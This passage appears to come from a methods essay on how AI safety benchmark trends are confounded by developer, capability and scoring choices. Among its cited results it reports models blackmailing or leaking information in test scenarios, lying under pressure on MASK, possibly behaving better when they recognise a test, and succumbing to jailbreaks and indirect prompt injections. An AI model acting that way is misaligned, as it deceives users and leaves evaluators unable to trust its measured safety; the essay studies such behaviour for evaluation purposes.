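
The weights depend only on the horizontal axis. In this example, 77% of the variation in the index (measured in squared distances) is between the two developers and 23% is within their ranges. The further apart the developers are on the axis, the more the pooled slope reflects differences between them.

A regression can separate the two comparisons by giving each developer its own intercept:

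safety of A's models = 112 − 0.4 × index

safety of B's models = 148 − 0.4 × index

Giving each developer a separate intercept restores the slope of −0.4. The intercepts now account for the 36-point difference between the companies at the same index value. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), for example, uses a separate intercept for each developer in every category of capability.

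Researchers can get the same slope by subtracting each developer's averages from its models' values and fitting one line to the differences. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) applies this method to families of related benchmarks. One metric's correlation was 0.68 between the families but 0.24 within them.

The choice of line changes the forecast. If developer A releases a model with an index of 145, the pooled line predicts a safety score of 77, while A's own line predicts 54.

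Pooling models can also reverse a correlation in real data. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tests whether skills carry over better between languages that a language model represents similarly. The correlation was +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51 within the three individual models, but −0.18 across all 396 results. The pooled correlation was negative because the model with the highest average similarity had the lowest average performance.

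### Why developers differ

Safety depends heavily on a company's choices. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes attempts to break the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find an attack that reliably extracted answers about biological misuse from one system, and more than 7 hours for the other. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards and which systems they give the strongest ones.

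Some of those defences are outside the model. A company may run a separate filter that blocks harmful answers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch such filters off. A chart may therefore compare one developer's model with another developer's model plus its filter. Filters often cover only some kinds of request, so the gap between two companies' results can also change with the topic of the test.

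Refusal behaviour differs just as much between model families. In the hospital-robot test, Nakao and Takemoto found average violation rates of 13.5% for Claude models, 28.0% for Gemini, 36.9% for GPT and 80.7% for Llama. All 17 Llama-based models violated medical ethics in more than 60% of cases.

Different developers' models also cover different parts of the axis. The Llama models in that study are from the Llama 3 generation, which Meta began releasing in 2024, while the Claude models start with Claude 4, from 2025. A chart against release date therefore has Llama mostly on the left and Claude on the right. The 67-percentage-point gap between their averages helps produce a downward trend, regardless of the trend within either family. This is probably one reason the pooled correlation with date was stronger than the correlations within proprietary and open-weight models.

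### Sibling models are not independent

Models from one developer often share training data, code and safety methods, so a second model adds less information than a model from a new developer would. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If *n* models come in groups of *m* per developer, and the safety scores of two models from the same developer have a correlation of *k*, the effective number of independent models is

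*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *k*)

Twenty models from five developers, with four models each and a correlation of 0.5 between the scores of models from the same developer, have an effective sample size of 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8. If models from the same developer always had identical scores, the effective sample size would be five, one for each developer.

The formula applies to an average safety score. For a pooled slope, the loss is greatest when each developer's models also lie close together on the horizontal axis. But when researchers compare models from the same developer, the similarity helps, because whatever those models share cancels out.

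Models that share a developer or base architecture are more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by nearly 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by nearly 8.

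Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. So twenty models from twenty developers may not be fully independent. The study's errors were on knowledge questions, and the models' safety scores could be more or less alike than their wrong answers were.

Models in the same family can share more than a training recipe. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies how models give in when users push back on their answers. Its three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, share a parent model, so their differences understate what separate training runs at those sizes would show. The study also found that susceptibility to different kinds of pushback shifted in opposite directions in the Llama and Qwen families.

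Models from the same developer can still differ widely. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how much performance ten models lost when something disrupted their interactions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but on one benchmark, one lost more than ten times as much of its performance as the other. Treating each developer as a single observation would discard such differences.

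### An audit of models from twelve developers

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on pooled and within-developer trends, in an audit that also covers how safety benchmarks score models. They measured capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU (500 questions on many subjects) and GPQA Diamond (198 questions).

They then compared this composite with two safety measures. To measure misalignment safety, they put each model in fictional scenarios 100 times and recorded how often it avoided blackmailing someone or leaking information. To measure jailbreak safety, they gave each model 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three published jailbreak prompts, and scored how well it resisted.

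Across the original 21 models, the rank correlation between capability and misalignment safety was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues expanded the panel to 41 models from 12 developers, 40 of which had usable misalignment results. The correlation weakened to −0.16, and among the 19 new models alone it was +0.07.

The 95% intervals are wide, running from −0.85 to +0.09 for the original panel and from −0.54 to +0.22 for the expanded one. The estimated change is +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so the data can't show whether the relation weakened or the first estimate was too strong. A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the change. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel, keeping the original number from each developer, the median correlation was still only −0.17.

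The correlation between jailbreak safety and capability rose from +0.08 across 21 models to +0.34 across 41, but the interval for the change again includes zero.

The trends within developers vary much more. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and each safety measure for the six developers with at least four models.

| Developer | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety | Number of models |
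|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Weighted average | −0.14 | +0.26 | |

More capable models tended to be safer on both measures if they came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and less safe if they came from Meta, Google or Mistral. For Qwen, the direction depends on the measure. The averages of −0.14 and +0.26 are close to the pooled correlations, but they describe hardly any of the developers. Giving each developer its own intercept would not solve this, because the regression would still fit one slope to all of them.

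Most of these correlations are very uncertain. If we put four models in random order, their rank correlation is 0.40 or stronger, positive or negative, three times out of four. Even a perfect order like Mistral's, in either direction, would arise by chance one time in twelve. The table is therefore weak evidence that Google's models get less safe as they improve, and better evidence that a single slope may not fit every developer.

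Differences between developers remained large after Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety ranks for capability. Across 33 models from seven developers, the effect size was 0.34 for misalignment safety and 0.57 for jailbreak safety. An effect size of zero means developers don't differ beyond chance, and a value near one means the developer accounts for nearly all the variation. Three models with nearly the same capability had misalignment safety scores of 0.99 (OpenAI's o3-mini), 0.70 (xAI's Grok-4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3).

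These differences may not come from safety training. MMLU and GPQA don't measure planning or tool use, which may matter in the scenarios. Wang and colleagues also ran each model only once per test, and results from the blackmail and leaking scenarios agreed only moderately. Their paper is a preprint, and they describe all the analyses as exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

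Wang and colleagues also warn about small panels of models. Across 18 models, there was almost no correlation (+0.02) between how well a model recognised harmless agent records as harmless and how well it avoided harmful tasks. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

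### Trends that appear only within developers

Pooling models from different developers can also hide a correlation that holds within a single developer's models. Nakao and Takemoto gave their 72 models harmless instructions as well as harmful ones, to see whether the safer models just refused everything. Across all the models, the correlation between violations and unnecessary refusals was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. But it was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models.

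Within each of these two families, the models that committed fewer violations refused more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused 33.5% of them. The pattern doesn't show in the pooled chart because families differ in how many violations they commit at a given rate of unnecessary refusals. Nakao and Takemoto looked at the two families separately only after noticing the pattern, and they didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so the result needs confirmation on new models.

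*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as emails or web pages. They tried to make the agent do something harmful without telling the user. Across 13 models, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success rate was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

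Within the Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often as capability rose, from 1.3% of the time against Haiku to 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus, the most capable of the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which come from different developers, both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The study concludes that a model's family and training recipe seem to matter more than its capability.

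Even the Claude models weren't tested under quite the same conditions, because the organisers left extended reasoning on for Haiku and switched it off for Sonnet and Opus. They also left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2. Three models couldn't process images, so they were tested on 29 scenarios instead of 37. Models from different developers often need such exceptions, so a shared axis can combine scores from different tests.

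### Leaving out and resampling developers

A simple way to check a pooled trend is to refit the line with one developer left out at a time. In the invented example, leaving out either developer changes the slope from +1.45 to −0.4, so the apparent improvement in safety comes entirely from the difference between the two companies.

In Wang and colleagues' data, the estimate of the supposed trade-off between recognising harmless records and avoiding harmful tasks ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on which developer they left out. Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks but −0.41 with misalignment safety. This difference of about 1.0 was much more stable, staying between 0.90 and 1.16 whichever developer they left out.

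This check can reveal that a trend depends on one company, but it can miss Simpson's paradox when there are many developers. If ten companies were arranged like A and B, each further to the right and higher up than the last, with safety falling from left to right within each company, leaving out any one of them would hardly change the rising pooled line. Researchers therefore need to look at the within-developer slopes as well.

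Resampling by developer gives a better idea of the trend's uncertainty. An ordinary bootstrap draws models at random, with repeats, until it has as many as the original sample, and then recalculates the trend. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the results to calculate an interval. This treats models from the same developer as independent. A cluster bootstrap draws whole developers instead and keeps each developer's models together.

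Resampling developers instead of models can change a conclusion. Wang and colleagues asked whether a benchmark of harmful tasks was more closely related to jailbreak safety than to misalignment safety. The difference between the two correlations was +0.59. Resampling models gave an interval from +0.07 to +1.10, which excludes zero, but resampling the eight developers gave an interval from 0.00 to +1.10.

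Sometimes the wider intervals make no practical difference. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, ranks four models from 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups, where the comparisons in a group share the same background literature. Keeping the groups together widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but all 10,000 draws still produced the same ranking.

A cluster bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of clusters. With two developers, half the draws contain the same developer twice. In the invented example, the slope is −0.4 in those draws and +1.45 in the rest. Resampling two developers also can't show how a third would behave.

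### When pooling is reasonable

The best argument for pooling models from different developers is that a single developer seldom has enough comparable models to establish a trend. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma with automatically generated attacks. Successive generations failed to refuse 59.4%, 45.5%, 68.7% and 33.9% of the attacks. A line fitted to the first three results rises by about 5 points per generation, but adding the fourth makes it fall by about 5.

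Safety trends are uneven within other model families too. *PandaGuard* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak attacks and defences, found that larger models of the same generation tended to be safer, but Qwen3 models could be less safe than the older Qwen2.5 ones. Models from one family may also cover too narrow a range of capability to reveal a trend, so the wider range of a pooled sample is useful.

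Pooling is also appropriate for questions about the market as a whole. If more capable models are safer on average, someone who switches to a more capable model may well get a safer one, even if the reason is that careful companies happen to make the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute pools models this way to describe the field's general direction, and says it doesn't aim to compare developers. To describe what users encounter, though, researchers should give more weight to widely used models, because an ordinary trend line counts an obscure model as much as a popular one.

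A trend in data pooled across developers can have a real cause even if it doesn't appear within individual developers. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern across languages. The correlation between a model's confidence and how much its answers depended on its written reasoning was −0.97 between languages and −0.01 within them. The paper argues that a cause acting on a whole language would produce this pattern. Likewise, if rich companies can afford both stronger models and larger safety teams, capability and safety will rise together across companies, even if making a particular model more capable doesn't make it safer.

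Developer intercepts can also remove a real effect of size. If one company makes only large models and another only small ones, the intercepts absorb any effect of that difference in size along with the difference in safety training. The within-developer trend is then estimated from small differences in size, and may miss an effect that appears only over a wider range.

A mixed-effects regression gives each developer its own intercept, but treats the intercepts as draws from a common distribution and pulls them towards the average, especially for developers with few models. Nakao and Takemoto fitted one to 45 open-weight models from four families. They estimated zero variation between families after accounting for size and release date, although the families' raw averages differed widely.

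This could mean that size and date explain the differences between families. But family and date overlap in the sample, so improvements that come from particular developers may appear in the regression as effects of date. Four families are also too few to estimate the variation between them well, and Nakao and Takemoto call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

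## When does a safety score that follows capability look like an effect of scale?

A safety test may partly measure general capability, even if it wasn't designed to. Scores on such a test rise as models become more capable, whatever their developers do about safety. Because capability tends to rise with size, training compute and release date, the scores do too, and a chart of them against any of these looks like evidence that larger models are safer. Comparing only one developer's models doesn't solve this, because the safety score still partly measures capability.

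### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues proposed a check for this problem in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They tested 26 open chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that differs most between models. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. A model's value on it is its capability score, which ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

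The capabilities correlation of a safety benchmark is the rank correlation between models' scores on the benchmark and these capability scores. Ren and colleagues reversed some of the safety measures so that a higher score always means a safer model. They also calculated a correlation with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
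|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less bias towards US stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists the attacks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
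| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA follow general capability as closely as ordinary capability tests do. MMLU, one of the 12 components of the capability score, has a correlation of 0.83 with that score. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability and compute.

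On the knowledge-based tests in the table (ETHICS, TruthfulQA and WMDP), the correlations with capability and with compute differ by less than 0.04, so a researcher who didn't know the models' compute could have used capability and reached nearly the same result. The substitution also works for sycophancy, but less well for MACHIAVELLI, the jailbreaks and CrowS-Pairs, where the correlations differ by 0.16 to 0.26. Part of that gap may come from the five models without a compute figure.

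Such gaps can occur even when capability and compute are very closely related. Their rank correlation was 0.965 across the base models (the versions without chat training). At that level, a safety test with a capabilities correlation of 0.82 must have a compute correlation between about 0.64 and 0.94, while one with a capabilities correlation of 0.29 could have a compute correlation anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.53. A strong correlation with capability therefore implies a fairly strong correlation with compute, but a weak one implies very little about how the test relates to compute.

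These are all open models from 2024 or earlier, with between 0.5 and 180 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model. The same benchmarks could correlate differently among the models of 2026. Ren and colleagues recommend checking again whenever developers adopt new training methods.

### When the test requires knowledge

To score well on TruthfulQA, a model must have learned which popular beliefs are false. A larger model has usually learned more facts, so it can score higher than a smaller one even if both are equally honest. ETHICS has a similar weakness, because a model can recognise what people consider wrong and still do it.

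Comparing a safety test with an ordinary version of the same test can show whether the safety score mostly follows general capability. AdvGLUE consists of language questions altered to mislead models, for example with typos and irrelevant sentences. Its scores have a correlation of 0.66 with general capability, compared with 0.62 for the unaltered questions, so the alterations did little to make the test measure anything else.

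Knowledge can also make a capable model look less safe. A model that answers more WMDP questions correctly knows more about dangerous subjects, which is why the correlation in the table is strongly negative. The test is designed to measure this knowledge, so its overlap with capability is intended.

The direction of a trend with scale can change over time. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews reported trends and cites the original TruthfulQA study from 2021, in which the largest models were the least truthful. By 2024, Ren and colleagues had found the opposite, so a researcher who extended the early trend would have predicted the wrong direction.

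Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to follow capability, whereas tests of a model's tendencies, such as sycophancy, may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring how each test correlates with capability, because plausible arguments about which benchmarks are independent of capability were often wrong.

### When a failed attempt counts as safe

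Some harmful tasks take skill to complete. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) provides 110 malicious tasks for AI agents, such as ordering a fake passport, and simulated tools for carrying them out. The harm score is the share of a task's grading criteria that the agent meets. In the passport task, these include using the tools in the right order and writing to the right address. The researchers record refusals separately.

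Wang and colleagues turned this into a safety score by subtracting the harm score from one. A model that refuses every task gets a perfect score, but so does one that attempts every task and fails completely. As a rough approximation,

harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × competence

Suppose a weak model refuses 20% of the tasks and meets 40% of the criteria on the rest. Its harm score is 0.8 × 40% = 32%, so its safety score is 68%. A stronger model refuses 50% and meets 90% of the criteria on the rest, which gives a harm score of 45% and a safety score of 55%. The stronger model is less willing to do harm, since it refuses more than twice as often, but a chart of these scores would show safety falling as capability rises.

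Real models fail in ways that fit this example. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower than GPT-4o and found that the older model more often invented inputs for its tools. It also tended to use several tools at once even when one needed the result of another.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B has the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, but nearly the lowest score on the science test GPQA. Refusals could explain the high safety score, since the largest Llama 3.1 model refused 88% of the tasks in the original study. Failed tool calls could also explain it, since the Llama 3.1 models often struggled to write them in the required format. The safety score alone doesn't distinguish refusals from failed tool calls.

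Jailbreaks make the overlap with competence stronger, because once an attack has removed most refusals, the harm score largely measures competence. With a simple jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 85% to 17%. On the harmful tasks it no longer refused, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as its score on harmless versions of the tasks (82%).

Researchers can separate a model's willingness to do harm from its ability by reporting refusal rates and scores on the harmless tasks next to the harm score. They can also record what a model chooses to do, regardless of how well it does it. *PropensityBench* does this by recording whether a model uses forbidden tools, which require no special skill.

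### When ability and safety training improve together

A safety score can correlate with capability even if the safety test requires no knowledge or skill. Post-training is again the obvious confounder, because the two scores rise together if developers improve their safety training with each more capable generation of models.

A model's safety score can change a lot while its size and capability stay the same. In AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave throughout a conversation, by adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The model's refusal rate rose from 49% to 83%, and its harm score fell from 48% to 17%. If a developer made a similar change through post-training in a new and larger model, a chart of safety scores against model size would make the improvement look like an effect of scale.

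### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it can tell the two apart. Suppose two models would each cause harm in 20% of real cases. The weaker one never recognises a test, so its measured rate is also 20%. The stronger one recognises half of the tests and always behaves well in those, so its measured rate is 10%. The safety score improves with capability even though both models are equally harmful in real use.

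There is some evidence that larger models could be better at recognising tests. Canale cites a benchmark of situational awareness, which includes telling test prompts from real ones, and reports that scores on it improve with scale. However, he notes that nobody tested a series of models that differed only in size. A model that can recognise a test also won't necessarily behave differently in one.

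### How the scoring rule can decide the result

Researchers can score the same models' answers to the same test in two ways and find a strong relation with capability under one method and almost none under the other. The clearest example is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If *c* is the model's confidence in an answer and *a*(*c*) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then

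Brier score = average of (*a*(*c*) − *c*)² + average of *a*(*c*) × (1 − *a*(*c*))

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error, and its square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The second, the refinement term, shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a model can improve its Brier score just by getting more answers right.

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Model B has the better (lower) Brier score, although only model A is well calibrated.

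Ren and colleagues found the same effect across real models. Among chat models, the correlation with MMLU accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score but only 0.201 for RMS calibration error. The contrast was just as large for image classifiers, at 0.985 and 0.152. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy hardly changes, but it is misleading for comparing models that differ widely in accuracy.

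How a test scores evasive answers can matter as much. In a version of TruthfulQA where models write their own answers, a reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Across chat models, this truthfulness score had a capabilities correlation of 0.33, which rose to 0.73 when answers also had to be informative.

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. They measured specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe, and balanced accuracy, which averages this share with the share of unsafe records it catches. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy clearly rose with capability as measured by MMLU (correlation +0.71), while specificity hardly did (+0.16).

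Across only the first nine models, specificity had a much stronger correlation with capability, at 0.85. Its weaker correlation in the larger sample doesn't make it the better measure, because a model that calls every record safe would get a perfect specificity score without recognising any danger. Catching unsafe records takes understanding, so a good test of that skill should probably be somewhat related to capability.

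R-Judge's official score, F1, has the reverse problem. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a fraction *u* of the records is unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe scores

F1 = 2*u* / (1 + *u*)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so calling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. A trend in F1 could therefore come from newer models calling more records unsafe, whether or not they are better at judging them.

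### Holding release date constant

Researchers can use a partial correlation to check whether safety is related to capability among models of similar age. It removes the part of each score that release date predicts and correlates what is left. If *r*_SI is the correlation between safety and the capability index, *r*_SD between safety and date, and *r*_ID between index and date, the partial correlation between safety and index given date is

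(*r*_SI − *r*_SD × *r*_ID) / √((1 − *r*_SD²) × (1 − *r*_ID²))

Suppose that safety has a correlation of 0.80 with the index and 0.85 with date, and that index and date have a correlation of 0.90. Then

safety and index, given date: (0.80 − 0.85 × 0.90) / √(0.2775 × 0.19) ≈ 0.15

safety and date, given index: (0.85 − 0.80 × 0.90) / √(0.36 × 0.19) ≈ 0.50

The safety score's relation with capability almost disappears after accounting for release date, but a moderate relation with date remains after accounting for capability. This suggests that something else that changed over time, such as safety training, matters more than capability.

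That reading may be wrong, because date and index are so closely related that small errors have large effects. If the correlation between safety and index were 0.75 instead of 0.80, the first partial correlation would be −0.07, and at 0.85 it would be 0.37. With 20 models, the 95% intervals run from about −0.32 to 0.57 for the first partial correlation and from 0.06 to 0.78 for the second, so the data couldn't establish that date matters more. On a chart of only record-setting models, date and index rank the models identically, so the formula would divide by zero.

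Measurement error can also bias the result. A release date is usually known to within a few weeks, but a capability index is a noisy estimate. Suppose date is related to safety only through capability. If true capability has a correlation of 0.90 with both safety and date, the correlation between safety and date is 0.81. If capability were measured perfectly, the partial correlation between safety and date, controlling for capability, would be zero.

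Now suppose that 20% of the variation in the index is noise. The correlations of the index with safety and with date both fall to about 0.805, and the partial correlation between safety and date rises to 0.46. Date seems to have its own effect because it contains information about capability that the noisy index lacks. This could partly explain why date seemed to matter more than capability in the earlier example.

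Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability in their audit, using MMLU and GPQA scores, and they list error in those scores as a limitation. After adjustment, AgentHarm safety still correlated at +0.72 with jailbreak resistance across 19 models, with an interval of +0.17 to +0.97 when they resampled developers. Capability as they measured it therefore doesn't seem to explain why the two safety scores agree. A more likely reason is that both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

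Testing the same models in several languages is another way to control for differences between them, because each model's capability varies by language while its size and training stay fixed. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) did this with 10 models in 10 languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, MMLU accuracy correlated at −0.47 with attack success rate and +0.84 with a measure of cultural sensitivity. With each model's average and each language's average removed, the correlations shrank to −0.03 and +0.23.

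Most of the apparent link between capability and safety therefore came from differences between models or between languages. This is evidence against a direct effect of language ability on attack success, but removing the model and language averages also removes much of the variation in ability. The study also couldn't separate the effects of language from those of country, because its scenarios differ by country.

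### Is safety gained through capability still safety?

If a larger model repeats fewer myths, its users get fewer false answers, and it hardly matters to them whether safety research or a larger training run caused the improvement. On this view, a high correlation between a safety score and capabilities is good news, because general capability gains are already solving the problem.

Ren and colleagues accept part of this. If a benchmark captures a desirable property and follows capability closely, they expect the property to improve in more capable models. But they conclude that safety researchers should then work on something else. They want safety research to make differential progress, which means improving safety relative to capability, beyond what would have happened anyway. A developer that trains a larger model and advertises its higher TruthfulQA score hasn't shown differential progress.

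They also point out that overall risk can rise while some safety scores improve. Growth in capability raised the models' TruthfulQA scores, but it also increased their knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A chart that includes only tests like TruthfulQA would mislead readers about how scaling affects safety.

This reply addresses where researchers should put their effort and who deserves credit, but it doesn't show that the gain in safety is unreal or that size played no part in it. If training a larger model makes it more capable, and greater capability makes it more truthful, then size did cause the improvement by increasing capability. Controlling for capability would remove this effect, so researchers should do it only if they want to know whether size affects safety in some other way, not if they want to know the total effect of size.

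A high capabilities correlation can also help forecast a safety score. If TruthfulQA scores have followed capability through several generations of models, a capability index may predict the next model's score well. But the forecast applies only to that score. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a better score is a poor reason to expect less deception.

Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Random numbers would have a near-zero correlation with capability, and a test with confusing questions might too. The correlation helps researchers rule out one explanation for a trend, but they still need separate evidence that the test measures safety.

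### Separating honesty from accuracy

Several of the same researchers later built a test to separate honesty, a safety property, from knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made to get someone else to accept it as true. A model can therefore be honest when it says something false that it believes, and it can lie even when its beliefs are accurate.

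The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a verifiable fact. To find out what a model believes, researchers ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. Separately, they give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. A second language model extracts the claims from the answers, and a program compares the model's statement with its belief.

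If the two differ, the answer counts as a lie. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and the accuracy score is the share in which the model's belief is true. In a sample of 150 examples, hand labels matched the automated results 86% of the time.

Across 27 models from five families, training compute had a rank correlation of +87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Models trained with more compute knew more but, if anything, lied more often. An honesty test that counted only correct answers would have made honesty appear to improve with scale.

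The honesty score does depend partly on capability, though. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, as small models do more often, the researchers record no belief and can't count the model as lying. This table shows the size of the effect in the published results for Qwen2.5, whose model sizes are known. The last column gives lies as a share of all answers that were clearly honest or clearly lies.

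| Qwen2.5 model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Lies among clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% |
| 1.5B | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 51% |
| 3B | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 52% |
| 7B | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57% |
| 14B | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 64% |
| 32B | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 60% |
| 72B | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% |

The share of lies more than triples from the smallest model to the largest. Among clear answers, it rises from about half to about two thirds. Larger models give clear answers and hold consistent beliefs more often, which explains much, but not all, of the apparent decline in honesty.

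Ren and colleagues made a similar correction by leaving out examples where a model had no consistent belief, which weakened the negative correlation with compute. When they applied the same correction to a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, they found no correlation. MASK is therefore good evidence that larger models in this sample weren't more honest, but weaker evidence that scale made them less honest.

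Later results on MASK disagree on the direction. *DeepSight* (2026) found that open models with more than 30 billion parameters had an average safety rate of 0.47 on MASK, compared with 0.40 for smaller ones. The larger models also did better on two other honesty tests. The two studies tested different models, and neither held post-training constant, so newer training methods could explain the difference.

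Post-training and other adjustments can change the score by more than this. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 88.3%, while the model it evaluates and the others in the comparison scored about 45%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that altering the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B while it answered raised its honesty on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%, with no change in its parameter count.

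Other tests also suggest that more knowledgeable models are not always more honest. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for use by the Dutch government, found a weak tendency for more factual models to be more honest. But GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, had the highest factuality score (0.76) and the lowest honesty score (0.14), so the general trend would have predicted its honesty poorly. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty.

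Even a measure of honesty that is independent of knowledge doesn't show how well a model can deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared MASK scores with how often 12 models won a social deception game as the imposter. The correlation was −0.16, far too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure, but to win as the imposter, a model also has to make other players believe the lie.

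## Can the effect of size be recovered when size is secret?

Outsiders can often tell which of two secret models is larger, but they can rarely say by how much, and the slope of a safety trend depends on both. They could estimate size from a model's answers, convert a capability score into training compute, compare models that one developer released together, or measure the effect of size on open-weight models and assume that it holds for proprietary ones. All of these approaches assume that different models had similar training, but models differ a lot in their safety training.

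### Estimating size from what a model knows

One way to estimate a model's undisclosed size is to test how many obscure facts it knows, such as when a small town in Maine was founded. The model has to have stored these facts, because it can't work them out as it could the answer to a mathematics problem. Experiments cited by Li suggest that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should need more parameters. Unlike an estimate from price and speed, this one doesn't depend on the developer's hardware or markup.

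Li's test, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes one about where the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, ends. Li sorted the questions by trying them on six models of increasing capability. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if Qwen3 32B answers it correctly but Qwen2.5 7B doesn't.

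A model's score is its share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(*N*)

*N* is the total number of parameters in billions, so a tenfold larger model answers about 16 percentage points more of the questions. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Solved for size, it becomes

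*N* = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

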